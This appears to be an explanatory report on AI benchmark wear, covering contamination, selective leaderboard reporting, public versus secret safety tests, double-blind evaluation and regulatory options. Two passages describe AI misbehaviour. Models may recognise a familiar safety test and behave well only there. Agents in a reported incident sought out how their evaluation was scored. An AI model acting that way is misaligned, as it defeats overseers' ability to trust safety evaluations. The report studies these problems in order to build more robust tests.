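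Requiring a clear improvement before publishing a result reduced false winners, but not enough. In the HELM Capabilities trials, the researchers published a result only if it beat earlier ones by more than half a point under some weighting. Per-criterion feedback still produced false winners in 67% of trials, compared with 8% for one-score feedback. Larger margins reduced the rate further but could also hide real improvements.

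Allouah and Duchi caution that ordinary development may rarely meet these conditions. Their attacker deliberately tried to overfit, using 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others. An organiser would probably not accept that many submissions from one company. But a developer with its own copy of a shared test can run it as often as it likes, and software that tunes a model automatically might exploit the scores without anyone intending it. The question also matters for safety tests, because MLCommons' AILuminate grades each type of hazard separately.

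### Evidence from language models

The most direct way to measure wear is to write a fresh copy of an old test and compare the scores. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, did this for part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common false beliefs. They wrote new questions by hand, without help from language models, and then checked in four ways that the new questions matched the old:

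1. Three models that predated TruthfulQA scored about the same on both sets.
2. The questions in each set were about equally similar to one another in meaning.
3. A language model trained to tell the two sets apart was right only 54% of the time, close to chance.
4. People shown two old questions and one new one picked out the new one 31% of the time, when guessing would give 33%.

Haimes and colleagues then tested 20 newer models, some of which scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. This is good evidence that access to the public questions raised scores, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The comparison of difficulty had a margin of seven or eight points for two of the three older models, so the new questions could have been somewhat harder.

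The study also can't separate contamination from adaptive overfitting. In an earlier experiment, the same three models had to fill in missing answers from TruthfulQA. Mistral 7B reproduced the exact text most often, in 15% of cases, yet it had the smallest gap. Memorised wording may therefore be a poor guide to how much a score is inflated, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

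GSM1k is a new test built to match GSM8k, a test of grade-school arithmetic. Haimes and colleagues report that its creators saw accuracy drop by up to 13% on the new test, mainly among models with downloadable weights. But Haimes and colleagues also checked GSM1k themselves and found that it did not match GSM8k closely enough, so some of the drop may come from differences between the tests.

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some companies could test many variants there privately and publish only the score they preferred. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. They couldn't see the private scores, so they couldn't measure how much Meta gained from being able to choose.

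To measure how much luck affects scores, researchers submitted two identical copies of one model to the Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. On the Arena's chess-style scale, a 17-point lead means winning only about 52% of direct comparisons, and the difference was well within the margin of error. But a company that published only the higher score would have gained several places without having a better model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

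Singh and colleagues also trained models on different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited, so this looks like training on the tested behaviour, in this case pleasing Arena users. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but anyone with access to the leaderboard could repeat the experiment with identical copies.

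Several problems can affect one test at once, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. The test contains 500 real software faults from public code, and a model solves one if its repair passes a set of automatic checks. OpenAI published the test in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it 18 months later, just short of the 19 months that the illustrative shared test needed to save money. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision.

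OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some checks required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others tested features it left out. These 82 problems make up about 16% of the test, so a model that couldn't guess or remember the missing details would score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which suggests the test had little room left to measure progress.

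OpenAI also tested for contamination by giving GPT-5 the details of each problem and up to 15 turns to draw out what three other models had memorized. A second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer. All three models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini needed only a problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible without inside information. If memorization explained all 31, it would have added about six points to GPT-5.2's score.

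The flaws lowered scores and the contamination raised them, so subtracting a fixed amount from a score on this test won't correct it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the test "Flawed", after earlier estimating that 5% to 10% of the problems contained errors. Epoch AI's own results rose significantly in February 2026, when it upgraded its scaffold, test environment and token limits, and neither contamination nor better models caused that rise.

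These studies give stronger evidence of contamination and selective reporting in language models than of the slow adaptive overfitting that worried the theorists. But adaptive overfitting may be harder to detect, because developers rarely publish how many versions they tested or how they used the scores.

### What this means for safety tests

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests of general ability. TruthfulQA is relevant to safety, but it measures truthfulness rather than refusals or dangerous skills. Much less evidence directly shows that reuse wears out the tests developers use to decide whether a model is safe to release.

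Training on a safety test can also make a model safer. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the harmful requests in a shared test. Its developer trains it on those requests, and the score rises to 98%. The model's refusal rate on newly written requests of the same kind rises from 80% to 92%. Of the 18-point increase in the test score, 12 points are a real improvement in safety and six are inflation.

The inflation still matters when a regulator compares developers. A rival model that had never seen the test might refuse 92% of both the old and the new requests. The two models would be equally safe as measured by the new requests, but the old test would score the trained one six points higher. As in any refusal test, the fresh items should include some harmless requests.

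For tests of dangerous abilities, a developer usually wants a low score, because a high one could delay a release. Contamination would tend to make a model look more dangerous than it is, while selection could make it look safer. If a developer ran a 500-item test of biological knowledge on 27 equally capable checkpoints and reported only the lowest score, that score would understate their ability by 4 to 5 points, on the same assumptions as before. Developers that test many checkpoints should therefore decide in advance which result they will use.

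A familiar test may also be easier for a model to recognise. GPT-5.5's written reasoning often showed signs of suspicion in one of Apollo Research's tests. If a model has read descriptions of a well-known safety test, it might behave well there and differently elsewhere. Its score would then be misleading even if it had never seen the test items. The fresh-copy method might miss this problem, because new items in the same style could be just as recognisable.

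### How to detect wear

The group that owns a shared test can combine several checks, since none of them catches every problem.

**Fresh items.** The group can hold back some items from the beginning or write new ones later. It should run both the public and fresh items on models that predate the public test, to confirm that the two sets are equally difficult. A small set can detect only large problems. With 500 public items, 500 fresh ones and scores near 70%, the gap in scores has to exceed about six points to be distinguishable from chance. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a leaderboard for search engines that used 5,793 public queries and only 45 private ones. The top entry on the public queries ranked third or fourth on average on the private ones, but its rank varied widely because there were so few private queries.

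Testers can probe a model's memory by giving it part of an item and asking for the rest, as OpenAI did. A model that reproduces exact details has almost certainly seen them. Failing to reproduce them is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the item, because it may have learned from the item without memorizing the details.

If a model solves a problem that requires unstated information, it has probably seen the answer. A group could also include a few items with deliberately wrong answer keys and leave them out of the published score. If a model repeatedly gave those particular wrong answers, the group would know it had seen the key.

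The organiser should count every scored version of a model, including private ones, and publish the total. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting how many private variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. If all 27 scores in the earlier example were public, readers could look at the average instead of a lucky maximum.

When the organiser changes the harness, scaffold or token limit, it should rerun a few older models on the new setup, as METR did when it moved to Inspect.

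### When to retire a test

Haimes and colleagues suggest retiring a benchmark when the gap between its public and private items becomes statistically significant. This rule is simple, but its outcome depends heavily on the number of items. A very large test could be retired over a gap of half a point, while a small one could stay in use with a gap of five. A better limit would reflect the decision the test informs. If a regulator treats models within five points of each other as equivalent, a gap of one point does little harm, but a gap of six is too large.

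The group should also choose its response according to the cause.

| What testers see | Most likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise on old items but not on fresh ones | Contamination or adaptive overfitting | Replace the old items |
| Scores rise on both | Models have improved, or training has taught them the tested skill | Keep the test, and check a different kind of task |
| The best models score near the top on both | Saturation | Write harder items |
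| Old models improve after a change to the setup | Better elicitation | Keep the test, but don't compare new scores with old ones |
| Reviewers find that checks reject correct answers | Faulty items | Repair or remove them, then rescore every model |

A worn test can still reveal failures. If a model complies with harmful requests that its developer has had years to train against, the developer has good reason to worry. A high score on those requests is weak evidence of safety, so the group can keep the old test as a minimum requirement and use fresh items to compare models.

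## Whether to publish a shared test or keep it secret

A group that holds back fresh items to check for wear already keeps part of its test secret, but it still has to decide how much to keep from developers and for how long. If a test is published, outsiders can check it, report its faults and judge whether to trust its scores. But developers can prepare for it, sometimes very narrowly, as some carmakers did for emissions tests, and models can learn from copies of it on the web.

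The group can publish part of the test and keep the rest secret. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend publishing a benchmark's design and keeping its content private. The design is what the builders set out to measure and their evidence that the test measures it. The content is the questions, the answer key, and the rules for marking answers and combining them into a score.

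### How secrecy affects what developers fix

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear compares testing in schools with policing speed limits. A small police force can't watch every road. Drivers face a small risk of a fine everywhere if it hides its locations, but a high risk on a few roads and none on the rest if it announces them. Lazear shows that the better policy depends on how burdensome good behaviour is for the people being tested and how expensive it is to monitor them.

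The same reasoning applies to a safety test. Suppose a model could have 100 flaws and a test covers 20 of them. Fixing a flaw costs the developer 1, while each flaw the test finds costs it 10 through delay, bad publicity or penalties. If the test is published, the developer knows which 20 flaws it covers and fixes only those. If the test is secret, each flaw has a 20% chance of being covered, so leaving one unfixed costs 2 on average. Fixing it costs only 1, so the developer fixes all 100.

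Now suppose a failure costs only 4. Under a secret test, leaving a flaw unfixed costs 0.8 on average, which is less than fixing it, so the developer fixes nothing. Under a published test, the developer still fixes 20 flaws.

In general, let n be the number of possible flaws, m the number the test covers, F the cost of a failure and c the cost of a repair. A secret test gets all n flaws fixed if

(m/n) × F > c,

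while a published test gets m flaws fixed if F > c.

A group can also compromise between publishing the test and keeping it secret. For example, it could publish a list of 79 flaws and test for 20 of them, chosen at random. Each flaw then has about a 25% chance of being tested, just enough to make fixing it worthwhile if a failure costs about four times as much as a fix.

| Cost of a failure | Secret test | Published test | Published list of 79, with 20 tested at random |
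|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 fixed | 20 fixed | 79 fixed |
| 4 | None fixed | 20 fixed | 79 fixed |

In a related result on policing, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) find in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* that a force that wants to minimise crime may do best with occasional intense surveillance at random times, instead of constant light surveillance. For an AI test, the group could publish the kinds of harm and attack that the test might cover, then draw the official items from that list. It could also enlarge the secret test. When a failure costs 4, all 100 flaws get fixed if the secret test covers 26 of them instead of 20.

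The example leaves out several things that matter for AI. It assumes every repair is real, but a developer that knows the exact test items can train its model on them and leave the underlying flaw in place. It also assumes the developer knows all 100 possible flaws. A secret test can't lead a developer to fix a flaw it has never thought of, but a published test might reveal that flaw. Finally, the example includes only one round of testing, so developers can't learn about the test's content from earlier scores.

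The biggest omission is what the regulator learns. When a failure costs 4, the published test produces 20 passes, from which the regulator learns nothing about the other 80 flaws. The secret test produces 20 failures, which accurately show that the model is unsafe. A regulator deciding whether to permit a release may therefore prefer the secret test, even though it led to fewer repairs.

### A simulated market for benchmarks

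Secrecy could also change what developers build over several years. Dave and colleagues explored this by simulating a market in which six AI developers compete for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds. An evaluator, a regulator, news media and four types of funder respond to events. Each developer's model has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. Developers split their budgets between research, safety and product work, and learn from their scores what each benchmark rewards. Language models made the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator in ten runs of each condition, and fixed rules made them in another 50.

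The researchers compared each benchmark's published score with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark matched best. They calculated satisfaction from the model's true abilities. When all 13 benchmarks went from public to private, the gap between score and satisfaction shrank on ten and grew on the three covering instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. With rule-based developers, the gap shrank on nine.

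The gap grew on some benchmarks because the hidden items tested a different mix of abilities from the public ones. The clinical benchmark mainly tests knowledge, but its hidden version put more weight on reasoning, where developers' models were stronger. Suppose a model scores 50 on knowledge and 70 on reasoning. It would score 57 on a public test that gives knowledge 65% of the weight, but the same model would score 60 on a hidden test that weights the two equally. When the researchers gave the hidden items the same mix as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared.

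With rule-based developers, this difference in marking accounted for 93% to 96% of the change in the gap. Changes in what developers built had no detectable effect on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. The simulation is therefore only weak evidence that secrecy makes developers build better models. It is more useful as a warning that a hidden test may not measure the same thing as the public test it replaces.

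Even that warning needs checking on real leaderboards. Dave and colleagues chose the simulation's six abilities, weights and customer needs, and starting with a different set of benchmarks changed which gaps grew. When they counted only customers who cared most about safety, four of the 13 results reversed. The simulation also leaves out the in-house tests that developers use for release decisions. The researchers present it as a source of hypotheses and say it does not predict any real market.

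### Practice items and hidden items

One way to keep the public and hidden versions of a test alike is to write them together. According to the *Robust Assessment Standard*, MLCommons' suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as AILuminate needed, and MLCommons split them into a public practice test and a hidden official one. Developers can use the practice prompts to see what kind of request to expect and to improve their models.

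Offering practice items while keeping the official ones hidden means paying for two sets. If items account for $1.5 million of the $2.5 million that the illustrative shared test costs to build, a second set raises the total to $4.0 million, and the number of developers needed for sharing to save money rises from four to six. Because the hidden prompts resemble the practice ones, a developer can also train its model on that style of request, which may raise the official score more than the model's safety in ordinary use.

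Testing a commercial model on hidden items also sends them to its developer. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the American university entrance test, where a candidate can memorise only a few questions. The developer's servers receive every question in full and can store it.

ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, has two levels of secrecy. Its organisers run a semi-private set on commercial models through the developers' interfaces, accepting some risk of a leak, and reserve a fully private set for contest entries that run without an internet connection. Santilli, in *Closed AI math benchmark*, considers ARC-AGI's combination of a large, representative public set and private test data perhaps the ideal arrangement. It is expensive to set up, because the organisers have to write several sets and match their difficulty. Its weakness is that the fully private set can't test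 a closed model unless the developer hands the model over. For closed models, the organisers therefore have to rely on the developers' promises not to keep the semi-private puzzles.

### Replacing items and releasing them later

Hiding test items is not enough if testers use the same ones indefinitely. Truong and colleagues recommend replacing hidden sets or generating new items, and limiting how often anyone uses them.

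Replacing some of a test's items can be much cheaper than building a new test, but the saving is real only if the remaining items are still sound. Suppose a group replaces a third of a shared test's items after a year, at a cost of $0.5 million, and keeps the same software so that developers don't have to adapt the test again. The test then costs $3.0 million to build and refresh over two years, and sharing it saves money if at least five developers take part. If the group replaced the whole test each year, it would need at least eight developers to save money, even if they adapted the test only once.

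Replacing test items makes scores harder to compare across versions. If scores fall after a change, the new items may be harder or the models may be worse. The group can keep some old items in each version and compare models on those, but developers have had the most chances to see those items.

A group that replaces test items can publish the old ones when it retires them. This lets outsiders check past scores and gives developers new practice material, at little cost beyond that of replacing the items. However, outsiders may not find a serious error until after a developer has relied on the score to release a model. The group should also never publish some items, such as instructions for making a weapon, because they are just as dangerous after the group retires them.

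### Publishing the questions without the answers

*CapBencher*, a method presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, lets a group publish a test without fully revealing its answers. Test builders write questions with more than one correct answer and randomly choose one of them for the answer key. If every question has two correct answers, a model that hasn't learned the key can average no more than 50%, however capable it is. A model that scores 70% on 500 such questions has almost certainly learned the key.

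This alarm makes the test less precise. Two models that can answer 80% and 60% of the questions would score 40% and 30% on average, and the group would need more than four times as many questions to tell them apart with the same confidence. Publishing may also be unacceptable if the questions themselves are dangerous.

Some tests don't need an answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, a program that checks proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, or at most $20,400 for the whole set, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. But solutions eventually become public, which weakens the test. Epoch AI (2026) reports that 17 of the problems have since been solved, although by late October it had not tested any model with training data recent enough to include the solutions.

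Few safety tests can copy this, because software can't judge most answers without an answer key. The Zero Energy cyber range comes close, because software can check whether an attack has compromised the network. But if anyone published the transcript of a successful attack, later models could learn the route from it.

### Published methods with secret items

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long tested face-recognition software on images that vendors never see. It often keeps the images secret even after a test ends. Any vendor can enter, and NIST publishes its protocols, results and analyses of errors, including how errors differ between demographic groups. The SAT's organisers similarly publish test specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

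This design requires spending on validation studies and outside reviews to replace public inspection. Its weakness is that readers have to trust the organiser about the test items. That is easier with a government institute than with a company that does business with the developers it ranks. Truong and colleagues cite Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards called SEAL and also supplies training data to AI developers. Some of its test questions could resemble data it sold to a client.

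Truong and colleagues would also keep the scoring rule private. Chatbot Arena publishes its ranking formula, which gives developers something to optimise for. But a secret rule can hide manipulation by the organiser. In the AgentDojo results, a different way of counting reversed the order of two models, so readers need to know that the organiser didn't choose the rule after seeing the scores.

Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer (2018), discussed by Truong and colleagues, suggest a compromise. The organiser announces two sets of scoring weights in advance and picks one at random, so developers have to prepare for both. In their model, this can work better than full openness if developers dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the organiser does. For a safety test, the organiser could make the random choice after developers submit their models and publish it with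 the scores.

### Double-blind testing

An evaluator testing a closed model normally either sends its test items to the developer or receives the model's weights from the developer. In August 2026, Google and several partners announced a test that avoided both. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) call it the first of its kind for a proprietary frontier-class model in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Double Blind Evals*.

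The method relies on a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. A test has five steps:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave and loads software that both parties trust.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of that software. Each party compares it with the fingerprint it expects, which would reveal a substitution.
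3. The developer sends in its model and the evaluator sends in its items, both encrypted.
4. Each party reviews the other's code and approves the run. A party can hide some of its code if the enclave restricts the hidden parts to approved functions that can't send data out.
5. The enclave runs the test and releases only the results that the parties agreed on.

In the pilot, AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on AILuminate prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff held the encryption keys and assessed the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used the same method for its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. The pilot was a large advance on a 2024 trial, in which Anthropic and the UK institute tested GPT-2, a model from 2019, on five rows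 of data.

Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing needed, so HAL's $40,000 programme would cost at most $2,000 more. Staff time for legal agreements and code review costs more than that. Nobody has published a price for the whole exercise. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* credits several years of support from Coefficient Giving, so a new user's costs would probably differ from the pilot's.

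The pilot still required trust in Google. The team couldn't rebuild Gemini's software from open components within the project, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Google also owned the model, ran the cloud service and operated the system that verified the software's fingerprint. An evaluator that doubted Google's honesty would want an independent body to verify the fingerprint. The method also has to work on larger models, which need many linked machines instead of the single graphics chip used in the pilot.

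Double-blind testing doesn't stop a developer from learning about the test through repeated scores, and it doesn't help if the items are wrong. A group should therefore combine it with limits on feedback and outside review of the items.

### Errors that nobody outside can see

Many errors can survive in a secret test, as they did in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's older set of very difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar.

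Similar rankings are reassuring for a leaderboard, but a danger threshold depends on the scores themselves. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in a test of dangerous ability, but 30% of the answer keys reject correct answers. If the faults are unrelated to difficulty, the model scores 42%. A regulator that acts at 50% would do nothing, even if the test ranked every model correctly.

Publishing a test doesn't guarantee that someone will find its errors quickly. SWE-bench Verified was public, and OpenAI took 18 months to stop using it. Epoch AI found the faults in FrontierMath while the problems were still secret. Before the first official score, the owner of a secret test should pay for AI-assisted review and for outside experts who agree to keep the items confidential. This can replace much of the checking that publication might have provided.

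### Secret from whom?

A test kept secret from the public may still be open to one developer. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for FrontierMath and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says OpenAI has access to the problems and solutions, except for a held-back set. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that most of the mathematicians who wrote the problems believed only Epoch AI would use them.

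Epoch AI later said that its contract had limited what it could disclose and that it should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians. In its reply in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, it describes a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the material. It also says that OpenAI supported the decision to keep a separate set hidden from the company.

None of this shows that OpenAI misused the problems. But a developer that promises not to train on a test can still use the scores to choose between versions of a model. A small held-back set might not reveal this. If a group shares 300 problems with a developer and holds back 50, and scores on both sets are near 50%, they would have to differ by about 15 points before the group could rule out chance.

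A group that accepts a developer's money should put the restrictions on that developer in writing, apply them to model selection as well as training, and tell the people who write the test items about the arrangement. It should also publish a list of everyone who has seen the items. Giving all developers the same access would be fairer still, since a secret test that one competitor can study is worse for comparing developers than a public one.

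### Keeping the items secure

Secret test questions can also leak through the test's records, because a transcript usually includes the question. In May 2026, METR accidentally exposed an endpoint in its public transcript viewer, and a bug in it could give access to unpublished evaluation data. The database was supposed to hold only less sensitive data, but METR had mistakenly included some sensitive model output. An outside security researcher found the flaw and reported it for a reward.

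METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public services from its internal systems, and it plans to hire a full-time security engineer. The cost of such staff could cancel much of what a small group saves by sharing a test. For illustration, if keeping a test hidden adds $400,000 a year in security costs, each of five developers pays $160,000 over two years, which is most of the $200,000 that each saved by sharing in the earlier example.

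Some precautions against leaks are cheap. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study supported by Google, lists seven security risks of letting outsiders test AI models, including accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that lasts too long. It recommends giving people only the access they need, for a limited time. A group can apply the same rules to its test items and delete unused copies.

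### The case for open evidence

Secrecy also makes it harder for people to learn how dangerous AI is. Cotra gives three reasons to publish as much evidence about risk as possible. Developers learn from each other mostly through public documents, because legal and social barriers make private exchanges difficult. Scientists outside the companies could contribute, and they have less to gain from faster development. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to benefit from hiring a friendly one.

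This is a strong argument for publishing results and methods, but a weaker one for publishing every test item. Cotra accepts that confidentiality and limited staff time rule out perfect openness. When she and her colleagues investigated the Hugging Face incident, they published their methods but not their prompts or code. She believes a careful reader can still interpret the findings about as well as she can.

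*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), similarly advises evaluators to share enough for others to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. For a hidden test, that would include the settings, the scoring rule, the grader's error rate and some retired questions. With these, readers can challenge a conclusion without seeing the questions still in use.

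### Models that recognise a test

Even when a test is kept secret from a developer, the developer's model is given each item during testing and may recognise the style of a well-known test. Publishing the method in detail could make this more likely. The group can reduce the risk by publishing what it measures and how it scores, but withholding the exact scenarios until it stops using them. Varying the style of the items also helps, though a secret item can still look like a test.

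Agents may also try to find out how a test is scored. METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident seemed mainly interested in learning how their evaluation worked. Testers should therefore keep answers and scoring software on systems that the model can't reach. They should also record any attempt to find them, because it is evidence about the model's behaviour whatever score the model gets.

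### Choosing a design

The group should first consider how hazardous the content is. If an item or its answer would help someone cause serious harm, the group should never publish it. Outside experts with suitable clearance can check the item instead, and double-blind testing can keep it hidden from the developer.

For less hazardous items, the next consideration is how much depends on the score. If a failure could delay a release or lead to a penalty, developers have a strong reason to prepare for the exact items, so the group should keep the official ones secret. If little depends on the score, a secret test gives developers little reason to fix anything, and the group might as well publish it.

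The more often developers use the test, the more often the group needs new items. Developers that want to test every checkpoint should use practice items, so that the hidden ones are used only for a few official runs. If official runs are still frequent, the group should replace part of the hidden set on a fixed schedule.

| Test | Stakes | Hazard | Official use | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness test for research | Low | Low | Frequent | Publish all items and replace them when they wear out |
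| Refusal test for comparing developers | High | Low, after removing dangerous items | Frequent | Public practice items, with hidden official ones that the group partly replaces each year and then releases |
| Test of help with biological weapons | High | High | A few times per model | Permanently secret items, a published outline of the method and double-blind runs |
| Simulated attack on a network | High | High while the attacks work on real systems | A few times per model | Items on the owner's server, with published results and delayed release of harmless parts |

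A group that is unsure about the hazard or the stakes should start with the more secret design, because it can publish items later but can't take them back.

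## What regulators gain from common tests

A regulator that applies one set of rules to several developers needs to know how their models compare. Suppose one developer reports that its model completes 30% of the tasks in an in-house cyber test, and another reports 45% on a different test. The second model may be more dangerous, or its developer may have written easier tasks. A common test could show which explanation is right, but it would also give every developer the same target to prepare for, and it couldn't cover risks that exist at only one company.

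### The regulator's four options

A regulator can require a common test, accept each developer's own evidence, require an outside audit, or employ its own staff to test models.

| | Common test | Developer's own evidence | Outside audit | State testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparability | High, if the setup is also fixed | Low | Moderate, if auditors follow one standard | High for the models the state tests |
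| Cost to the state | Moderate, for building and replacing the test | Low | Low if developers pay, plus the cost of supervising auditors | High |
| Burden on small developers | Moderate | Low if the regulator accepts any reasonable evidence | High | Low |
| Speed of revision | Slow if a law names the test, faster if an agency can replace it | Fast | Fast for methods, but findings go out of date between audits | Fast if the agency keeps skilled staff |
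| Ease of gaming | Easy if the items are fixed and public | Easy, because the developer picks the test | Moderate, because the developer may pick the auditor | Hard, though a model may recognise the test |

A regulator that wants to compare developers has to use the same scaffold, budget and scoring for each, as well as the same test items, because the setup also affects scores.

The burden on small developers depends mostly on fixed costs. Suppose adapting a common test costs $0.3 million, as in the earlier example, and an audit costs $2.0 million. These costs would be 0.06% and 0.4% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million, but 3% and 20% for one that brings in $10 million. A regulator can exempt small companies, but then nobody checks a small developer that trains a dangerous model. State staff could test that model at little cost to the developer.

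A regulator would probably do best to combine common tests with audits. It could require a common test for dangers that all leading models share, such as help with cyberattacks, and audit training and internal use, which differ between companies. It would also need some technical staff of its own, or it would have to rely on developers to say when the common test was no longer useful.

### Who should build the test

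Regulators who choose a common test still have to decide who should write it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere, compares four approaches. A government institute can build a test alone, build it with contractors, pay a third party to build it independently, or leave the work to AI companies. The regulator applies the memo's nine criteria in two steps, first identifying who is able to build a particular test and then choosing the most suitable of them.

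Some of the criteria concern the risk. If a test requires classified information about engineered pathogens, a government institute is the natural choice to build it. Thurnherr and colleagues caution against overusing this argument, because many biology tests need no security clearance, such as those that measure how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory problems. They would give the work to whoever can finish it fastest if serious harm could come soon and no good test exists.

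Other criteria concern the method. A test that uses the same questions for every model needs little special access, while one whose prompts are tuned to a particular model may need as much access to build as to run. Tests of open models also need deep access, because an attacker could download and retrain the model.

These criteria can favor different builders. A government may have the classified data for a biology test while only the developer has access to the model's internals, which is a good reason to build the test jointly. Joint work takes more coordination, but it leaves the government with staff who know how the test was made. Thurnherr and colleagues note that interpreting a result can require detailed knowledge of how its test was developed, so a regulator that buys a finished test should also get the builder's records.

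### What an audit can add

A common test measures a model, but an audit can also examine the company that develops it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits that use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims. They would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), describing how much confidence an audit can give.

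| Level | What the auditor can establish | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | Baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential access and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Still more, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
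| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

AAL-1 already matches the best of current practice. A regulator that required AAL-4 today would therefore be asking for something no auditor can deliver.

The paper also recommends that each finding include the conditions under which it holds, and lapse when those conditions change. A common test could help with this, because a regulator could have the developer rerun it after every significant update and ask the auditor to look again if the score moved by more than an agreed amount. This would cost much less than repeating the audit each time.

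Audits will be hard to compare until auditors agree on what an audit involves. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team. That would make a full audit expensive and worsen the shortage of evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the American accounting board. This new body could set standards and withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

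Chiodo and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards also warn that auditors who work alongside a company's staff may become too friendly to criticise it. A test with a fixed scoring rule leaves less room for this, but a model's answers may still depend on who appears to be asking. Krywko describes research by Transluce that found such effects, which were small on average, with models tending to answer AI company employees more cautiously. A regulator that identifies itself in its prompts could also get more cautious answers, so it should present the same tasks under several identities and compare the results.

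### What the law requires

The EU comes closest to requiring standard tests. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Charnock and colleagues quote an appendix to the Code that requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The Code allows exceptions, such as when a company has searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one. The Act and the Code create demand for shared protocols and outside evaluators, but neither specifies a test that every company must take.

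The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the part of the act on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Each company writes its own framework and defines its own danger thresholds, so it could choose a weak test, use it as promised and pass the audit.

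The act has some safeguards against this. The framework must explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, so a company that ignored a widely used common test might have to justify the omission. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, which would suit a shared format for results. The company chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The public gets a redacted copy of the audit report.

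Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the maximum penalties under the Illinois act as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the larger penalty is less than 0.6% of annual revenue for any company that has to hire an auditor. Illinois could still enforce a federal test, because the act lets developers comply by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has designated. If that rule included a common test, a developer that had chosen this route would break Illinois law by skipping it.

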